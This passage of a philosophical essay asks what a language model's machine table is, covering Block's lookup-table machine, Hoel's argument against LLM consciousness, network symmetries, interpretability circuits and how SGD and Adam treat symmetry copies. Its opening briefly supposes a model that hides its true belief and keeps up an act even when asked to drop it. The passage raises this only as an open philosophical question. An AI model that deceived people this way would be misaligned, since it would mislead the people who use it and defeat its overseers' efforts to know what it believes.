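Behaviourists also have trouble accounting for actors. Block describes how different combinations of mental states can produce the same disposition. Someone in pain with ordinary preferences can be disposed to behave just like someone who feels no pain but has an overwhelming desire to seem in pain. Similarly, one system might believe that Paris is the capital and say so sincerely, while another believes that Lyon is the capital but always acts as if it believed the capital was Paris. If their probabilities matched after every possible text, including texts that ask them to drop the act, they would have the same machine table on the function view. Whether a language model could be such an actor is an open question, and it doesn't seem like one that a definition should settle.

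The behaviourist can point out that people judge pain by behaviour and language models by their output. Putnam replies that we learn little about what something is from how we check for it. People can tell that a stove is hot without measuring the average energy of its molecules, even though heat is molecular energy.

### Block's machine with a stored list of replies

Actors are less of a problem for a behaviourist account of intelligence because, as Block observes, it is hard to see how something unintelligent could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. He therefore considers an improved version of Turing's test, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and designs a machine to refute it.

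The machine has to converse by typing for an hour. English has a finite number of words, and people type at a limited speed, so only a finite number of conversations could fit into the hour. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which the second speaker's contributions make sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator continues with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

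The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a joke, the wit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. He compares the machine to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games would be brilliant, but they would not be evidence of that person's own ability at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

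One can imagine building the same machine for a frozen language model by running the model once on every text that fits in its context window and storing the resulting probabilities. A simple device then finds the current text in the store and reads out its row. The device has the same network function as the model, so on the function view it has the same machine table. The store is that table written out in full. If having the right table is enough for believing that Paris is the capital of France, the device believes it too.

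*Behaviorism and psychologism* answers Block by arguing that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. That may work against Aunt Bertha, whose lines a team wrote in advance, but it doesn't help with the copied language model, because any fault in the copy's linguistic behaviour would also be a fault in the model's.

Psychologism doesn't require all minds to work alike. Block imagines Martians who are indistinguishable from us in conversation but whose psychology is engineered differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they are intelligent. His conclusion requires only that one kind of processing disqualifies a system from being intelligent. Someone could accept it and still treat all symmetry copies of a network as equals, since swapping or rescaling units doesn't turn a calculation into a search through stored answers.

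### Hoel's dilemma about consciousness

Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, uses substitutes like Block's machine to argue about theories of consciousness. The paper is about experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain, not belief. Its central theorem bears on the function view because it covers every program that computes a given function.

The argument grew out of a dispute over integrated information theory, which grades a system's consciousness by a measure of its causal structure. A recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, can score above zero on this measure, but a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way, scores zero. Doerig and colleagues pointed out, in what became known as the unfolding argument, that a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs can replace any recurrent network. The Coke network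 is recurrent because its "next state" output returns as the input *s* along with the next coin. For customers who insert at most three coins, three copies of the network in a row, each passing its next state to the following copy, form a feedforward network that gives the same outputs.

Hoel and Johannes Kleiner generalised this. In their framework, researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing two judgements about what a system is experiencing. The first is a prediction, made by applying the theory to data about the system's inner workings, such as a brain scan. The second is an inference the experimenter makes from what the system says and does, such as a report of seeing red. If the two repeatedly differ, the theory is false. Replacing the system with one that behaves the same way but works differently can change the prediction without changing the inference.

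Hoel's Theorem 3.1 applies this to programs:

1. For any function *f* that a computer can compute, there is a shortest program that computes it, K(*f*), and which program that is depends only on *f*.
2. Let N be the program that a theory of consciousness makes predictions about. N and K(*f*) give the same output for every input.
3. If the theory predicts something different for N and for K(*f*), the inference from behaviour is still the same for both, so the theory is wrong about at least one of them and is falsified.
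4. If the theory always predicts the same for N as for K(*f*), one could derive its predictions from *f* without ever looking at N. They then have the same source as the inferences and can never conflict with them, which makes the theory trivial.

K(*f*) exists once one has chosen a programming language and a way of breaking ties between equally short programs, even if nobody can find it.

The charge of triviality is less secure. A theory's verdict and an experimenter's can both be based on the function and still conflict. Suppose a theory says that a system is conscious only if it can multiply three-digit numbers. This theory depends only on the function, so it treats N and K(*f*) alike. If a system that could not multiply such numbers reported in every way it could that it was conscious, an experimenter who trusted its reports would have evidence against the theory. A theory is immune from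 evidence only if it interprets the function in the same way as the experimenter does, as when someone says that to be conscious is just to act conscious. Hoel's definition of triviality fits that case well, but not every theory based on inputs and outputs has to take that form.

If we applied the same reasoning to belief, the function view would be open to the charge that it is trivial, and the exact-weights view to the charge that it is falsified. A rescaled copy of the network could serve as the substitute in the falsification argument, because a theory that based beliefs on the raw weight values would make different predictions for the copy, even though the copy would give the same answers.

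Hoel then applies the theorem to language models. A lookup table has no memory and no flow of information between parts, so a theory that called it conscious could be based only on the function itself and would be trivial. Hoel connects the table to a language model through a series of substitutes. A table can be written as a network with one hidden unit for each entry, like the four-unit Coke machine. The two-unit machine behaves the same way with fewer units. Hoel calls this difference compression and argues that no theory can be based on it, because it can vary while the behaviour stays fixed. A wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate a language model as closely as one likes, so the language model's other distinguishing features, such as its many layers, also vary while the behaviour stays the same. Hoel concludes that deployed language models of the basic kind are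 not conscious.

*Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, Hoel's plainer account of the proof in The Intrinsic Perspective, stresses that the proof isn't a probability estimate and doesn't rule out every artificial consciousness. The proof supposedly doesn't apply to humans because they never stop learning, which a fixed table can't imitate.

### The size of the lookup table

Block put the number of possible hour-long conversations at 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe. In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, julianrdcosta did a similar calculation for Pythia-12b, an openly available language model with a vocabulary of 50,688 tokens and a context window of 2,048. About 4 × 10^9635 different texts could fill that window. Storing an eight-byte probability for every possible next token after each text would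 take about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes, while the model itself takes about 40 gigabytes.

julianrdcosta's post argues that Hoel's comparison fails because an inference from behaviour requires some behaviour to observe, and nobody will ever observe this table doing anything. A commenter writing as the paper's author replies that science doesn't limit itself to counterexamples that can practically be built. The commenter argues that if someone could define a machine that would refute general relativity, physicists would still be concerned even if it were too big to build.

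Block had given a similar answer. Behaviourists were making a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely possible machine is enough to refute them. But Putnam offered functionalism as an empirical hypothesis, and he required the rival brain-state theory to hold only for physically possible creatures. By that standard, a table that can't fit into the universe would not count against the function view. Block doubts that physics rules his machine out, since matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, but that possibility is weak support for an objection.

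julianrdcosta describes two chips that multiply single digits. One reads the answer from a memory with 100 cells, and the other calculates it by shifting and adding. The chips have the same table on the function view, as do the two-unit and four-unit Coke machines. Few people would credit either chip with beliefs, so the example is less disturbing than Block's, but both chips are small enough to build.

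The size objection doesn't affect Theorem 3.1 either, because the shortest program that computes the model's function can't be longer than the model's own code and weights. That program would fit on a laptop, although it might be too slow to use. In practice, the objection does show that anyone who has a long and sensible conversation with a machine can be sure it isn't reading its replies from a complete list.

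### Whether the evidence stays the same

Hoel's argument depends on what we infer from behaviour staying the same when one system replaces another. In *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, jacktlab objects to the separation between behaviour and experience behind this. Suppose Alice holds that the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its particles. She measures the energy, predicts a temperature of about 100 °C, and finds that the thermometer agrees. It would be silly to complain that she has only explained why the mercury rose and hasn't shown that the gas was really at 100 °C, because "temperature" is a name for whatever makes mercury rise and paper burn.

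jacktlab argues that the complaint makes sense for consciousness only if experience is something beyond its causal role and has no physical effects of its own. Illusionists reject the first assumption because they think that once we have explained why people report experiences, there is nothing left to explain. Interactionist dualists, who believe that a non-physical mind acts on the body, reject the second. A comment under that post, again written as if by Hoel, replies that a proof is strong if it leaves only these two extreme positions. It adds that neither position would help language models, because if consciousness is an illusion, they don't have it either, and a non-physical mind would have to act inside a computer without disturbing the machine code.

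In a follow-up, *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails*, jackmastermind complains that Hoel never defines consciousness. Someone can also distrust behaviour as evidence without accepting Hoel's conclusion, as Babic and Wilson do when they argue that we cannot currently establish whether today's AI systems are conscious.

The thermometer comparison is much harder to reject for belief than for pain. Only a minority of philosophers hold that pain is nothing beyond its causal role, but functionalists hold this about belief, and some philosophers go further and identify a belief with a disposition to behave. If they are right, a theory of belief can stay close to behaviour without being empty. The second horn of Hoel's dilemma is a much weaker objection to the function view of belief than it would be to a function view of consciousness.

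Block's chess player suggests a different objection. The player's games are evidence of genius only until we learn that the moves were copied, so what we can infer from behaviour depends on what we know about how it came about. An experimenter who learned that a lookup table had produced a report of pain could reasonably stop trusting the report. A theory that treated the table and the language model differently would then no longer conflict with the evidence.

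Hoel considers a stronger restriction, on which researchers test theories only in humans and ignore what substitutes report. He objects that a language model's behaviour would then be no evidence of consciousness, so people who think language models are conscious would have no reason to believe it. Researchers could avoid that result by ignoring reports only from systems known to replay stored answers. But they would then have to decide before the test which mechanisms make a report worthless, and Hoel wants to keep such judgments out of the evidence.

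### Restricting how the function is computed

A functionalist could add that the function must be computed in the right way. Block considers such a proposal, based on Newell and Simon's remark that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly by a method whose computational demands don't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

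Block finds the condition either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a cleverly compressed version of his machine might pass. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might fail, because our methods may also only postpone it. He also considers a machine that simulates every particle in a philosopher's body to work out what the philosopher would type. This machine could avoid the explosion, since it solves the same equations over and over, but Block thinks it isn't doing philosophy. This judgment is more debatable than his judgment about the stored list, because a simulation this detailed has states that correspond to everything going on in the philosopher's brain.

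His main reply is that adopting any such condition means conceding psychologism. A behaviourist can't accept that, but a functionalist can, because Putnam's theory always allowed internal states to matter. The concession is a problem only for functionalists who identify the machine table with the computed function, since two devices that compute the same function could now differ in whether they think or believe, and the table would have to record the difference. The table might do so by recording causal organisation. According to *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, a physical system implements an automaton only if causal relations among its states mirror the formal relations among the automaton's states.

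## The view that the machine table is the internal organisation

On the organisation view, a network's machine table includes the hidden states between input and output. Two networks have the same table if we can pair every hidden state of one with exactly one hidden state of the other, so that paired states lead to paired states and give the same output. Such a pairing, called an isomorphism, ignores the labels of the states and the numbers that represent them, and preserves only how the states lead to one another.

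### Matching the states of symmetry copies

The network 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1) and its copies pass this test. The table below shows the activations of the two hidden units at x = 1, and what happens if an experimenter doubles the activation of the unit that computes ReLU(2x − 1), or of that unit's counterpart in a copy.

| Network | Hidden state | Output | Hidden state after doubling | Output |
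|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | 3 − 2 = 1 | (2, 2) | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Units swapped | (2, 1) | −2 + 3 = 1 | (2, 2) | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| First unit rescaled by 10 | (10, 2) | 3 − 2 = 1 | (20, 2) | 6 − 2 = 4 |

State (a, b) of the original network corresponds to (b, a) in the swapped network and to (10a, b) in the rescaled one. Both rules are reversible, so the pairing is one-to-one. No input puts the original network in state (2, 2), but the copies match it there too. This matters because a machine table includes rows the machine never uses.

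The two Coke machines fail the test. In the two-unit machine, A and B have only three combinations of activations: (1, 0) after a nickel in S1, (0, 1) after a dime in S2, and (0, 0) in the other two cases. The four-unit machine has a different hidden state for each of the four cases, so the two machines' states can't be matched one to one.

### Computing the same function in the same way

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence. Pylyshyn (2010), in *Computation and cognition*, an article first published in 1980, treats people and computers as physical systems whose behaviour follows rules for handling symbols. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also arrives at them in the same way. According to the seminar exchange *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, strong equivalence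 requires the internal states to match exactly at the level of the program, but the hardware may differ. The two Coke machines are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to detect a difference in method from hidden states alone. Their transformers decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can do this by sorting the list and comparing it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or by counting duplicates. Sun and Toneva hand-coded four sorting methods and two counting methods and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. They then measured how well a linear transformation could turn one network's hidden activations into another's. On their scale, 1 means that two methods were indistinguishable by this measure and 0 means that they were always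 distinguishable. The sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting methods. The hidden states therefore differed by method, even though the networks gave nearly the same answers.

Identifying the internal organisation is harder for psychologists than for neural network researchers, who can read and overwrite every hidden state in a network. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times and verbal reports can't favour one program over a rival with the same outputs unless the program's states correspond to types of brain state.

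### States made of components

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), the philosopher David Chalmers used the idea of matching states to define what it is for a physical system to run a computation. His definition requires a mapping from the system's states to the automaton's states. For every row of the automaton's table, being in a state that maps to the row's state and receiving the row's input must reliably cause the system to produce the right next state and output. The word "reliably" excludes cases like Block's bucket of water, which goes through a suitable series of states only by coincidence.

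In the simplest kind of machine table, each state is a single label such as S1. Chalmers prefers a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of component states. Each component has its own rule for how its next value depends on the whole list and the input, and each component must correspond to a separate element of the physical system. A system is much less likely to meet these conditions by chance. If the list has 1,000 components with ten possible values each, there are 10^1000 possible states, and the system has to follow the rules in every one.

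Chalmers doesn't discuss language models, but his reason for preferring components applies to them. A device that looks up stored probabilities has one state for each text. If no two texts produce the same activations in a frozen model, the model also has one hidden state for each text it could read. The model's states then match the device's one to one, with the same transitions and outputs. If matching whole states were enough, the organisation view would give the model and the device the same table, which its supporters wanted to avoid. Requiring components to match distinguishes the two, because the model's hidden units affect one another in ways that no parts of the stored list do.

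One also has to choose what counts as a step. The definition lets a component's next value depend on the whole current state in any way, so an automaton can do a very long calculation in one step. For a transformer, it would be natural to count at least one step per layer.

### Rotating the residual stream

The rotational symmetry of the residual stream makes it difficult to choose the components. The compression method *SliceGPT* (2024) relies on this symmetry. *ARO* (2026) points out that the symmetry holds only if the whole model uses the same rotation.

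An example is a network with one hidden unit, no normalisation and a residual stream with two coordinates. The rotation turns (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b).

| | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stream before | (10, 5) | (2, 11) |
| Weights into the unit | (1, −1) | (1.4, 0.2) |
| Activation of the unit | 5 | 5 |
| Weights out of the unit | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Stream after | (15, 5) | (5, 15) |

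The whole states match because every rotation is reversible, but the individual coordinates don't. The unit changes only the first coordinate in the original, but it changes both in the copy. No single coordinate in the copy holds the number 10, although one can recover it as 0.6·2 + 0.8·11.

Chalmers calls it "a natural requirement" that each component be a distinct physical region, but adds that there may be alternatives. The copy implements the same automaton if a component can be a weighted combination of the stream's coordinates, but a different one if each coordinate has to be a component with its own place in memory.

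The example suggests a compromise, since the hidden unit has an activation of 5 in both networks. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) states that the queries, keys, values and feed-forward hidden activations of a full transformer also stay the same under a rotation of the stream. One could therefore say that single hidden units matter but single coordinates of the stream don't. The distinction isn't arbitrary, because each hidden unit applies its activation rule to its own sum, so mixing two units would change what they do. The parts of the model that read the stream start by taking weighted sums of all its coordinates, which they can do equally well along rotated axes.

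Normalisation complicates the compromise. The same paper shows that if RMSNorm's learned scales are all different and stay in the normalisation layer, the only rotations or reflections that leave the network's results unchanged are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates. But an engineer can move the scales into the next weight matrix without affecting any result. It would be odd if this choice determined whether a coordinate was part of the machine's organisation.

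Training is another source of special coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that in theory a coordinate of the stream should be no more likely to encode information than a random direction, but that this does not hold in trained models. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In support, the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a model of 12 million weights had no special coordinates when trained with plain gradient descent on random batches instead. A suitable rotation would spread an Adam-trained model's special coordinates over many others without changing the function the model computes, so they seem to reflect how the network learned more than how it works.

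### Merging redundant states

Even without components, one has to decide when two states count as different. Suppose a machine starts in state E, reads a string of 0s and 1s, and reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd.

| State | Report | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | even | E | O |
| O | odd | O | F |
| F | even | F | O |

The machine is in F rather than E if the count is even and at least one 1 has appeared. This difference never affects its output. To minimise the machine, we first group the states by their output, which gives {E, F} and {O}. Then we split any group whose members go to different groups after the same digit, and repeat this until no group splits. E and F both stay in their group after a 0 and both go to O after a 1, so their group does not split. Merging them leaves a machine with two states, which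 switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s, implies that there is only one smallest machine for each such job. Two input strings are equivalent if the machine's reports will be the same from then on, whatever digits follow. Strings that lead to the same state are always equivalent, so any machine for the job needs at least one state per class of equivalent strings. The class of a string and the next digit determine the class of the longer string, so the smallest deterministic machines, which have exactly one state per class, differ only in the names of their states.

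The Myhill-Nerode theorem creates a problem for the organisation view. If we treat a frozen language model's list of next-token probabilities as its report, the theorem's equivalence classes depend only on the network function. Merging redundant states therefore gives the same minimal table for all networks that compute the same function, whatever happens inside them, and the organisation view becomes the function view again. In the four-unit Coke machine, the hidden state for a dime in S1 and the one for a nickel in S2 both lead to a Coke, no change and S1. Merging them leaves three states, which match those of the two-unit machine.

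Merging also brings back the problem of Putnam's animals with cut motor nerves. If someone sets a trained language model's output weights to zero, all of its states merge into one, and the table no longer includes its inner response to a question about France.

Functionalists have a reason not to merge states in such cases. They define a state by its causes as well as its effects, whereas minimisation depends only on effects. A machine can enter F, but never E, from O, so E and F have different causal roles even though they have the same effects on the reports.

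Keeping every redundancy would be excessive, though. We can replace the term 3·ReLU(2x − 1) with two identical units whose outgoing weights are 1.5 each. The network now has three hidden units, so its components no longer match the original's one to one, but it hardly works in a new way. A sensible rule would be to merge exact duplicates, which have the same causes and effects, and keep states separate if their causes differ. Under this rule, the two Coke machines still have different tables.

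### Treating the orbit as the object of study

If symmetry copies share an organisation, anyone studying it should look for what the copies have in common. Dong and Cheng (2026) propose this for networks with one hidden layer in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*. They treat the orbit, rather than the individual list of weights, as the natural object, and they work in a space where each orbit is a single point. In the two-unit example, the unit that computes ReLU(2x − 1) switches on at x = 0.5 and adds 6 to the slope of the output in every copy, whether its weights are 2, −1 and 3 or 20, −10 and 0.3.

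*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* similarly proposes rewriting transformers' computations in terms of relations that don't depend on internal coordinates. The score between a query and a key is such a relation, since it stays the same when a symmetry changes both vectors.

An orbit can contain more information than the function. Dong and Cheng warn that networks with the same function may belong to different orbits, and their model with squaring units provides a simple case:

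(x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂²

Each side of the identity (x + y)² + (x − y)² = 2x² + 2y² can be read as a network with two hidden units, each of which squares the weighted sum of its inputs. The 2s on the right are outgoing weights. The networks compute the same function, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the left-hand network has the hidden states (4, 0) and (0, 4), while the right-hand network has (1, 1) both times. The states of the two networks therefore can't be matched one to one, so the networks have different tables on the organisation view. Theorems about recovering weights from functions address how often ordinary networks differ in this way.

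The orbit doesn't settle which components matter, because the orbit itself depends on which symmetries one allows. If one allows only permutations and rescalings of hidden units, each coordinate of a transformer's residual stream keeps its identity. If one also allows rotations, the copies no longer all share the same coordinates. A functionalist therefore has to decide what counts as organisation before choosing the orbit.

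### Whether a network has a single internal organisation

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to identify the algorithm a network uses by examining and altering its activations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's standards lead to a unique answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output.

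Their search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a circuit, in every way that was consistent with the activations. This gave 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for units whose activations tracked the algorithms' steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates.

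To see how one circuit can have so many interpretations, suppose a unit's activation is 0 for the inputs 00, 0.4 for 01, 0.5 for 10 and 1 for 11. If every activation above 0.2 counts as "true", the unit is an OR gate. If only activations above 0.7 count, it is an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.45, it copies the first input.

This result is compatible with the network having a definite organisation. The unit has the same four activations on every reading, and the ambiguity appears only when someone reduces them to true and false. Chalmers accepts that there is no single mapping from an object to "the" computation it performs, since anything that runs a complex computation also runs many simpler ones. Whether it runs a given computation is still an objective matter. Méloux and colleagues call their explanations incompatible because each names a different algorithm, or a different place for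 it, as the explanation of the same behaviour. Many of these explanations could be true together if they are read as claims about how the states can be grouped.

Some ways of grouping states are too permissive, however. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a test that overwrites part of a network's state with the value it would have had for another input, then checks whether the output changes as it would under a given algorithm. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network passes for any algorithm if the mapping between their states can be arbitrarily complicated. In their experiments, even language models with random weights scored 100% on identifying who receives something in a sentence, because the mapping itself performed the task. An isomorphism between networks therefore proves very little unless it uses simple mappings,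 such as the reorderings, rescalings and rotations above.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks may not be representative of language models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They found the circuits by testing how the models copied tokens from earlier in the text, using rarer tokens in some tests and more common ones in others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search for circuits picks from a set of interchangeable ones. Their tests detected the difference between small transformers trained to use two different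 rules, which makes the conclusion more credible. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a functional test on its own set of circuits and found they were not interchangeable, so one can't assume that different-looking circuits always do the same thing.

A network's organisation can include several circuits that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer, "Scar", is reached through Simba. Copying the activations of twelve selected hidden units from a question about the main character often made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve units. In one model, four units were enough to change the preferred answer to the *Lion King* question. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases,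 and in 17 of these, two subsets with no units in common could each do so alone. Preference was measured by comparing the scores of the two answers, not by the text the models generated. Both subsets are in the same network, so this is evidence of redundancy, not of two rival organisations.

Functionalists have difficulty choosing a level of detail. A network's organisation is definite when described in terms of all its hidden units and their activations, but few networks other than symmetry copies are likely to share it. More networks could share a table with coarser states, but several such tables may fit one network, and a state that looks like the belief that Paris is the capital of France might appear in only some of them. Sun and Toneva face the same choice when they compare algorithms. They define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction because they found that defining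 it without fixing a level gives pathological results. A theory of what beliefs do would have to determine the level for beliefs, because the activations fit many levels at once.

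## The view that the machine table is the exact weights

On the exact-weights view, every weight is part of the state, so even swapping two hidden units gives a network a new table. This avoids having to decide how finely to describe the network's hidden states, a decision the organisation view requires.

The best argument for such a strict rule is based on learning. In Putnam's tables, two states can give the same output for an input and still be different states, because they lead to different next states. If the table includes training, two networks that compute the same function can differ in this way, because the same training can turn them into networks that compute different functions.

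### When symmetry copies learn alike

Training reduces a loss L(w), which measures the network's error on some data. The gradient ∇L(w) has one entry for each weight and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights:

new w = w − η∇L(w)

where η is the step size.

Permutations, sign flips, rotations and rescalings all multiply the list of weights w by some matrix S. A symmetry leaves the loss L unchanged, so L(Sw) = L(w) for every w. Suppose a network with weights w and its copy with weights Sw each take one training step on the same data.

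1. Differentiating L(Sw) = L(w) gives Sᵀ∇L(Sw) = ∇L(w), so the copy's gradient is (Sᵀ)⁻¹∇L(w).
2. The copy therefore moves to Sw − η(Sᵀ)⁻¹∇L(w).
3. The original moves to w − η∇L(w), and S times this is Sw − ηS∇L(w).
4. The results of steps 2 and 3 are equal only if SᵀS∇L(w) = ∇L(w).

This holds for every gradient only if SᵀS is the identity matrix. A matrix S with this property is orthogonal, and multiplying by it preserves all lengths and angles.

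Permutations, sign flips and rotations are orthogonal transformations. Copies of a network made with them keep computing the same function as the original if they train on the same data in the same order. This also holds for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of data for each step. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) proves that rotating the whole weight space rotates the path of SGD with it.

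Rescaling is not orthogonal. If a unit's incoming weights are ten times as large as the original's, they need training steps ten times as large to stay in that ratio. But their gradient is a tenth as large, so their steps are too. Many of the matrix transformations of queries and keys in attention are not orthogonal either, such as one that doubles a coordinate of every query and halves it in every key.

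### One lesson, different results

A copy that fails this condition could still end up at another point in the original's orbit, and the two networks would then still compute the same function. A network with one hidden unit shows that this doesn't generally happen with rescaling. Its output is a·ReLU(wx), and it is trained on a single example, x = 1 with a target of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. If the output is 1, a step of gradient descent adds 0.01·a to w and 0.01·w to a.

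| w and a before | Output before | w and a after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.0201 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 1 | 0.2 and 10.001 | 2.0002 |
| 0.01 and 100 | 1 | 1.01 and 100.0001 | 101.0001 |

All three networks start with the same function. After one step, the second has learned the right answer and the third has far overshot it. The first needs about 130 steps to reach 1.99.

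The first two networks do end up with the same function again, since both settle where a·w = 2. In a larger network the difference can be permanent. Suppose that there are two inputs and two hidden units, and each unit receives only one of the inputs:

output = a₁·ReLU(w₁x₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x₂)

The only training example is the input (1, 1) with a target of 4. If all four weights start at 1, the units learn equally fast, and the network ends up computing 2·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂). If the first unit starts at w₁ = 0.1 and a₁ = 10 instead, the initial function is the same, but this unit learns about fifty times as fast as the other. It therefore accounts for nearly all of the change, and the network ends up computing about 2.96·ReLU(x₁) + 1.04·ReLU(x₂). Both networks give the right answer for (1, 1), but for the new input (1, 0) the first outputs 2 and the second outputs about 2.96.

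### A quantity that training preserves

The difference between such copies can persist throughout training. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the one-unit network's w changes at the rate e·a and its a changes at the rate e·w, where e is the target minus the output. So w² and a² both change at the rate 2e·a·w, and their difference, w² − a², stays constant. It is 0 for the network that starts at (1, 1) and −99.99 for the one that starts at (0.1, 10).

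Du, Hu and Lee proved the general version for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018). For each hidden unit, gradient flow preserves the sum of the squared incoming weights, including the bias, minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. In the network 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1), the first unit has the value 2² + (−1)² − 3² = −4. After rescaling by 10, the value is 400 + 100 − 0.09 = 499.91. Every positive factor gives a different value, so the value identifies which rescaled version of the unit the network has.

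Zhao and colleagues compare this to Noether's theorem in physics, which connects symmetries to quantities that stay constant, such as energy. They also report that in small two-layer networks, the conserved quantities correlate strongly with how fast training converges and with the kind of solution it reaches.

Real training takes finite steps, which change the conserved quantity slightly. In the one-unit example, the first step changes it from −99.99 to about −99.98. *Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) shows that for SGD, under suitable assumptions, the error scales with the square of the step size. The paper also derives the conserved quantities of an attention layer, so transformers have them too.

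A defender of the exact-weights view can appeal to the conserved quantity. It is a definite fact about a network that no one could discover by talking to it, and it systematically affects what the network would learn.

### Adam and rotated transformers

Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar algorithm, which leaves fewer harmless symmetries. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this gives g/(|g| + ε) for a weight with gradient g, where ε is a tiny constant. Nearly every weight therefore moves by about the full step size, whether its gradient is large or small.

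Reordering the weights only reorders these steps, and flipping a weight's sign only flips the sign of its step. But rotating the weights doesn't generally rotate Adam's steps in the same way. For example, a gradient of (3, 4) gives a step in the direction (1, 1). The rotation that turns (a, b) into (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b) changes the gradient to (−1.4, 4.8), which gives a step in the direction (−1, 1). Rotating the original step would instead give the direction (−0.2, 1.4). *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that reorderings combined with sign flips are the only orthogonal transformations that always change Adam's steps in the same way as the gradient.

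Adam doesn't preserve rescalings either, although it can narrow the gap between the copies' outputs. With a step size of 0.01, it adds 0.01 to each weight of the one-unit network, so the copy at (1, 1) then outputs 1.02 and the copy at (0.1, 10) outputs 1.10.

| How the copy was made | Same function after gradient descent? | Same function after Adam? |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | yes | yes |
| Sign flip | yes | yes |
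| Rotation | yes | not in general |
| Rescaling | not in general | not in general |

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested the prediction about rotation on pairs of small transformers that learned addition modulo 47, in which 40 + 10 makes 3. The two networks in each pair started with the same function, but one had rotated queries and keys in every head. Both trained on the same data in the same order. For comparison, Singh also trained pairs without a rotation, whose starting weights differed by random amounts of about 10⁻⁷. After one step of Adam, the rotated pair's logits already differed about 10,000 times as much as the comparison pair's. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the rotated pair's attention scores were 56% apart. With SGD, the rotated pair stayed as close together as the comparison pair.

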